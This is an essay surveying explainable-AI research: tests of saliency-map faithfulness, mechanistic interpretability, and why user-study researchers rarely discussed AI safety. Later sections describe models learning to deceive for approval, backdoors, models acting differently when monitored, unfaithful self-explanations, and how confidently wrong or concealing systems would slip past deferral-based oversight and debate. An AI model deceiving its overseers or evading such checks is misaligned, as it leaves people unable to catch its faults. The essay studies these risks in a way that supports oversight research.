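Researchers had little reason to study the inner workings of the models in their usual test cases. The two-feature apartment model consists of two weights and a constant, so anyone who reads them has seen the whole model. In many other experiments, people had to accept or reject one recommendation at a time, and a description of a network's neurons would not obviously help them decide.

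Images were the other common type of data. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that around 2020, machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. They cite a count in which more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers referred to the main computer-vision conference as to any of the language conferences.

Researchers could still study the internals of image classifiers. Olah and colleagues did so with InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, the same collection of pictures that several of the user studies drew on. If the test cases contributed to the move away from inner workings, it was probably because researchers treated the models as sources of advice, though this is also an inference.

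### Tests of explanations that needed no participants

Researchers did not need to recruit participants to test whether an explanation was true of a model. The 2018 WHI program included two such tests, and a third came out that autumn.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to check whether the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest really matter. The obvious test is to blank them out and see how far the network's accuracy falls. The trouble is that a network trained on ordinary photographs has never seen one full of blanks, so its accuracy may fall simply because the picture looks strange. The remedy was to retrain:

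1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking.
5. Repeat with randomly chosen pixels and with the output of an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

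In the 2019 version, published at NeurIPS, the network correctly classified 76.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.5% with it. So most of the drop without retraining came from the pictures being unfamiliar to the network.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Removing features in that order without retraining the model quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held up until all 12 useless features were gone.

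Three common methods (the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) did no better than random pixels on three large sets of images. Neither did SmoothGrad, which averages maps from 15 noisy copies of the picture. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other measures how much they vary.

One weakness of the test is that the retrained network differs from the one the method explained, and may find the same information in pixels that the first network ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores.

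Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, asked whether similar inputs get similar explanations. For an input x, they searched nearby inputs x′ for the one that changed the explanation f most, relative to the size of the change in the input:

instability at x = largest value of (distance between f(x) and f(x′) ÷ distance between x and x′)

If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their explanations are 0.2 apart, the ratio is 2. If the explanations are 2 apart, the ratio is 20. No particular value is ideal, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods.

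LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier but not of a small neural network. In another test, a network assigned probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 to two almost indistinguishable pictures of a bull mastiff, but their saliency maps looked very different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the main objection themselves. If a network relies on background noise in one picture but not in the next, a faithful explanation should change, and a developer looking for bugs would want to see that change. The measure also rewards uninformative explanations, since one that was identical for every input would score a perfect zero.

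The third test was the "sanity checks" of Adebayo and colleagues. Besides replacing a network's weights with random numbers, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a zero might be labeled "seven". They trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of these labels, then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that looks the same for both networks cannot be showing how pictures relate to their labels. Maps from the plain gradient changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit, so they would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know about the shuffling.

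Visual inspection was also unreliable in the weight test. With several blocks of the network randomized, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer bore any relation to the original signs.

The table compares two methods across the tests.

| Test | Question | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
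|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Does the map change? | Yes | No |
| Shuffled labels (Adebayo and colleagues) | Does the map change? | Yes | Somewhat |
| Remove and retrain (Hooker and colleagues) | Do its top pixels matter more than random ones? | No | No |
| Small changes to the input (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola) | Does the map stay similar? | Often not, though LIME was worse | Not tested |

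The plain gradient passes the first two tests because it depends on what the network learned, but fails the third because it does not pick out the most informative pixels. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that such tests measure different properties, so a method can look faithful in one and unfaithful in another. Someone choosing a method in 2018 would have got conflicting results, which is a fair reason for wanting to test explanations on people instead.

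All three tests also evaluated explanations that score the input. A method could pass them all without showing what the network does with the pixels it highlights.

### Where did research on internals grow?

In 2018, Olah began trying to work out what neurons compute by reading their weights. In *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues proposed studying small parts of a network closely, as a biologist studies parts of an organism. They called a group of connected features a circuit.

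Their clearest example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. The pictures the researchers generated to excite one of these neurons as much as possible were full of curves. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family started. They could also read from the weights how the network builds a curve detector out of simpler detectors. They then set the weights by hand, based on this understanding, and the result behaved much like the original.

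None of this work required users. Olah and colleagues wanted claims that an experiment could refute, so anyone who understood a circuit should be able to predict what would happen when its weights changed. They admitted that such claims cover far less than a network's overall behavior. Some neurons were also hard to describe simply, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Their evidence that different networks learn the same circuits was anecdotal.

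These articles appeared in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of the researchers then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and extended the work to language models in a series on the company's site.

A second group worked on language from the start. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers had been analyzing the internals of neural networks since at least 2016. One of their tools was the probe, a small classifier used to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020, ACL added a track on the subject to its main program.

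Research on the inner workings of models grew quickly in the same years as user studies, but in other places. Much of it was hard to find, even for specialists. Until mid-2023, researchers in the Circuits tradition mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many language researchers did not know that this community was growing.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split through the uses of the word "mechanistic". In its strictest sense, the word describes research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output. For example, some components of a language model help it continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and looking at what came next. People also use the word more loosely for any study of model internals, for the work of one particular community, or for interpretability as a whole. Olah coined "mechanistic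 interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which faced growing skepticism, partly because of the sanity checks. The failures of saliency maps may therefore have led some researchers to study users and others to study model weights.

### Drift or division of labor?

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek describe two cultures of explainable AI. BLUE XAI serves customers and patients, who need simple explanations of decisions about them. RED XAI serves developers and researchers, who want to explore and fix a model and can handle complicated explanations as long as they are faithful. Biecek and Samek argue that RED XAI gets too little attention, based on a selection of highly cited reviews from 2023. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) treats the two as complementary, with RED explanations for developers and auditors and BLUE ones for the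 public.

That division of labor is not the same as the split between internals and user studies. Biecek and Samek count the LIME paper, with its husky classifier, as an influential example of the RED perspective, yet LIME never looks inside a model and was tested on students. Biecek and Samek also want each method to bring a measurable benefit to the people it is for, including developers.

Some researchers treated testing explanations and testing how people used them as parts of the same job. Been Kim co-wrote the 2017 call for tests with people, as well as the retraining benchmark and the sanity checks. After working on the sanity checks, Adebayo asked human testers whether they would recommend faulty classifiers for sale.

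The larger communities are better described as drifting apart than as dividing the work. If they had divided it, one group would have established which explanations were faithful and passed those to the other to test on people. But Rong and colleagues found that most user studies did not check faithfulness first, and the Circuits researchers did not need anything from the user studies. Saphra and Wiegreffe show how easily such distance arises even between people who use the same methods. For example, one popular guide to the field classified a technique called activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper it credited with the technique.

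### Taking internals research to users

By 2023 and 2024, papers on mechanistic interpretability were about as common at the main machine-learning conferences as papers on feature attribution. The two areas had also begun to overlap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a critique of a test for saliency maps, was on the program of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2026 and calls feature attribution a foundational building block of such research.

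Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work on model internals from their criticism when its main aim is to understand deep learning scientifically. They are stricter about methods meant to help someone. For example, they cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which explanations based on sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behavior.

The tests of sparse autoencoders and labeled concepts described earlier were also discouraging, though in both cases software stood in for the user.

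Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites people to take part in a study of their experiences with mechanistic interpretability, including what they use it for and where they run into trouble. These users seem to be mostly researchers, since the sheet includes questions about research projects. Like the early interviews in HCXAI, such a study can show what people want from these tools, but a controlled experiment would be needed to show whether the tools help them.

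## Why did this branch say so little about AI safety?

Researchers at the workshops usually used "safety" to mean that people should be able to rely on a model's output without being harmed. They rarely discussed the main worry in AI alignment, which is that a capable system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. The most likely reasons are that the models they studied could not do this and that the organizers cared most about people already affected by AI. Even so, the researchers ran experiments on human oversight of AI, which alignment researchers also consider a safety problem.

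### What "safety" meant in the calls

ICML's organizers wrote in the 2017 description of WHI that they wanted predictions to be "safely used by decision makers". The harm they had in mind was a bad decision, such as the wrong treatment or an unjust sentence.

In the 2021 HCXAI proposal, Ehsan and colleagues listed healthcare, finance and automated driving among the safety-critical fields that used AI. They thought that in these fields skepticism might matter more than unlimited trust, because over-reliance can cause harm. They recommended learning from human-factors research, which had long studied excessive trust in aircraft and driving automation.

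The call for the 2022 HCAI workshop at NeurIPS included "reliable, safe, and trustworthy" among the principles of human-centered AI. Its 15 suggested themes included fairness, privacy, accountability and governance, but not safety. One talk on that year's NeurIPS program, "Beyond Safety", proposed a "value-sensitive approach" to design. Alignment did come up, since one poster had "value alignment" in its title and another was called "Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values".

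### What did alignment researchers want from transparency?

At first, AI safety researchers asked explainability researchers for very little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a badly designed system could cause accidents. One was "reward hacking", in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Another was "scalable oversight". People cannot inspect everything the robot does, so it has to learn from signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy with the office. The paper mentioned transparency only in a single line, in a list of related problems.

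Amodei and colleagues also wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential to cause harm. Most of the user studies described earlier tested such systems.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gave transparency a larger role. Engineers who could inspect a system's inner workings might foresee and avert a catastrophe. Requiring a system to be explainable might also rule out some behavior that is too surprising to explain.

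*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made the most specific requests. The table compares five of these requests with what researchers could learn from a user study of a loan or image classifier.

| Request | Could such a user study help? |
|---|---|
| Help people know when to override a model | Yes, by measuring over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Make a model's statements about itself honest and faithful | Only partly, since faithfulness needs a separate test |
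| Find "backdoors", which are hidden behaviors set off by a trigger | Partly, if the researchers plant a trigger first |
| Discover abilities that nobody has noticed | No, because the model only gives one fixed kind of answer |
| Notice a model that behaves differently when monitored | No, because the model has no way to tell |

For the fourth request, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested trying to predict a model's abilities from its weights alone. They noted that GPT-3, an early large language model, became able to do arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. For the fifth, they warned that a system trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people without malice, because deception earned more approval. They compared this to Volkswagen building cars that cheated on emissions tests.

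### Fallible or misleading?

The researchers who ran the user studies assumed that a model would sometimes make mistakes, but not that it would try to hide them. The simulated AIs in the meal and maze experiments were wrong only where the researchers had chosen, and LIME calculates its weights the same way whether or not anyone finds them convincing.

This assumption fails if a system's training rewards it for convincing people. Suppose raters approve 40% of wrong answers that come with a plain explanation and 70% of those with a persuasive one. Whenever the system cannot find the right answer, training will push it toward the persuasive explanation. The user studies had found that people often prefer explanations that do not help them, and such training can teach a system to exploit that preference.

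HCXAI researchers did consider deliberate deception when they wrote about dark patterns, but the deceiver was a designer and not the AI.

More recent work shows that a language model's explanation can leave out what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the written reasoning of three models, which reliably changed their answers. When the researchers asked why the answers had changed, the models failed to mention the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead. Anyone who believed those explanations would have been misled, but this doesn't prove that the models intended to deceive, since they may have been unable to identify the cause.

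### Why did the subject rarely come up?

One possible reason is that the researchers belonged to separate communities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, a field concerned with fairness, accountability and harm to people today. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure rose to 89.7% when they removed the 200 best-connected authors, so a fairly small group accounted for much of the collaboration between the two fields.

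The camps overlap more than those figures suggest, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both sides. Some of the division may come from vocabulary, because Roytburg and Miller associate "transparency" with ethics and "interpretability" with safety, though both terms concern models that people cannot read. A more serious limitation is that the 12 conferences included FAccT but not CHI or IUI, where most user studies of explanations appeared. The map therefore shows a divide in neighboring fields and does not measure this branch directly.

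Funding probably reinforced the separation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Roytburg and Miller say that effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, heavily influenced AI safety and made extreme risks a priority. DARPA's program focused on tools for end users. Neither point shows what researchers would have studied with different funding.

Some AI researchers also regarded long-term risks as an unsuitable topic. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. She may have been more likely than others to notice such remarks because she worked for the Future of Life Institute, which wanted more attention to long-term risks.

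The models available at the time are a better explanation of what researchers tested. Nobody could use a loan classifier to study a system with hidden aims, and few people had access to anything that acted on its own for long. These limits don't fully explain what researchers chose to discuss, because Amodei and colleagues faced them too in 2016 and still wrote about future systems. But once language models could argue and give reasons, researchers soon began testing whether people could supervise them. By 2026, HCXAI itself had moved on to AI agents.

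A focus on present harms fits the workshop texts well. The 2022 HCAI call included questions about discrimination in lending, hiring and criminal justice, and Timnit Gebru gave a keynote on research rooted in communities. Some ethics researchers chose this focus on principle, arguing that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Supporters of the opposing "scoping argument" say that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on.

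These arguments explain why researchers would choose different problems, but they do not show that the problems are unrelated. A judge who defers to a biased risk score and an engineer who defers to a deceptive agent both fail to catch a machine's mistakes.

### Is over-reliance a safety problem?

This branch was arguably doing safety research under another name. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people who cannot tell when to override a model may "cede too much control" to it. Experiments by Bansal, Buçinca and others had measured that kind of deference on a small scale.

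Lawmakers depend on human oversight too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the GDPR's right to human intervention and the EU AI Act's oversight requirement. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

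People may also misunderstand what overseeing a system involves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. This is a reasonable check, but it saves no work and is impossible when the overseer can't do the AI's task.

Some alignment researchers have accepted the connection. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call the supervision of stronger AI "fundamentally an HCI problem". They cite several of the user studies from 2019 to 2021 as evidence that explanations and confidence scores do not reliably lead people to trust a system the right amount.

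The overlap is still partial, because a person who has learned when to overrule a fallible classifier may not have learned to spot a system that conceals its faults.

### Can people supervise a model that knows more than they do?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people can sometimes improve on a stronger model, mainly when they handle only the cases where the model has low confidence. Explanations have had mixed effects.

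In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question a language model that answered 75% of the items correctly. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% with the model's help. This was still significantly less accurate than the model, so they would have done better to accept its first answer every time.

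Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right more often than the others when the model was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall (73% versus 69%). In a second study, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. This was probably partly because people answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy will become less useful as models answer more questions correctly.

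Jain and colleagues divided the work differently, according to how confident the AI was. Their AI system checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

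The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on the hard cases. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, without making people less accurate when the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%.

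Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the raters with evidence came from the same pool as those without it and worked later. In a still later round, raters without help had improved so much that evidence no longer made a difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The method also relies on the system having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A system that was confidently wrong or hiding something would not send the case to a person.

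In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people could find errors in a model's written reasoning. They showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a single planted error. People preferred reasoning organized into plans or smaller problems, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms and were less willing to check answers they trusted. Buçinca and colleagues had found the same gap between preference and performance with photographs of meals.

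*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a task in which people could rarely check the answers themselves. High-school graduates, 25 in each group, judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Kambhampati had co-authored the poster on value alignment at HCAI in 2022.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
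|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgment. The table does not support the first conclusion very well. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they were as accurate overall as people who saw arguments on both sides. The one-sided argument is a clearer cause for concern, because it slightly increased acceptance of wrong answers, yet people rated it the most helpful. With only about 100 wrong answers per group, all of these differences could be due to chance.

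### Letting two models argue

In "debate", a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that each side will expose the other's errors. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for a single answer, much as an ordinary AI adviser explains its recommendation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

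Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and consultancy on unfamiliar topics such as supersonic aircraft, in five experiments with 507 human participants. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. It did not change significantly after they talked to a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%).

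Debate seems to have helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident voters raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with each other made no difference.

Debate had mixed results when weaker language models acted as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because companies would need automatic judges to check more output than people can read.

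Debate and consultancy come closer to the alignment worry than the older user studies did, because one model is trying to convince people of something false. But the researchers told it to do so, and they know which answer is true. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.
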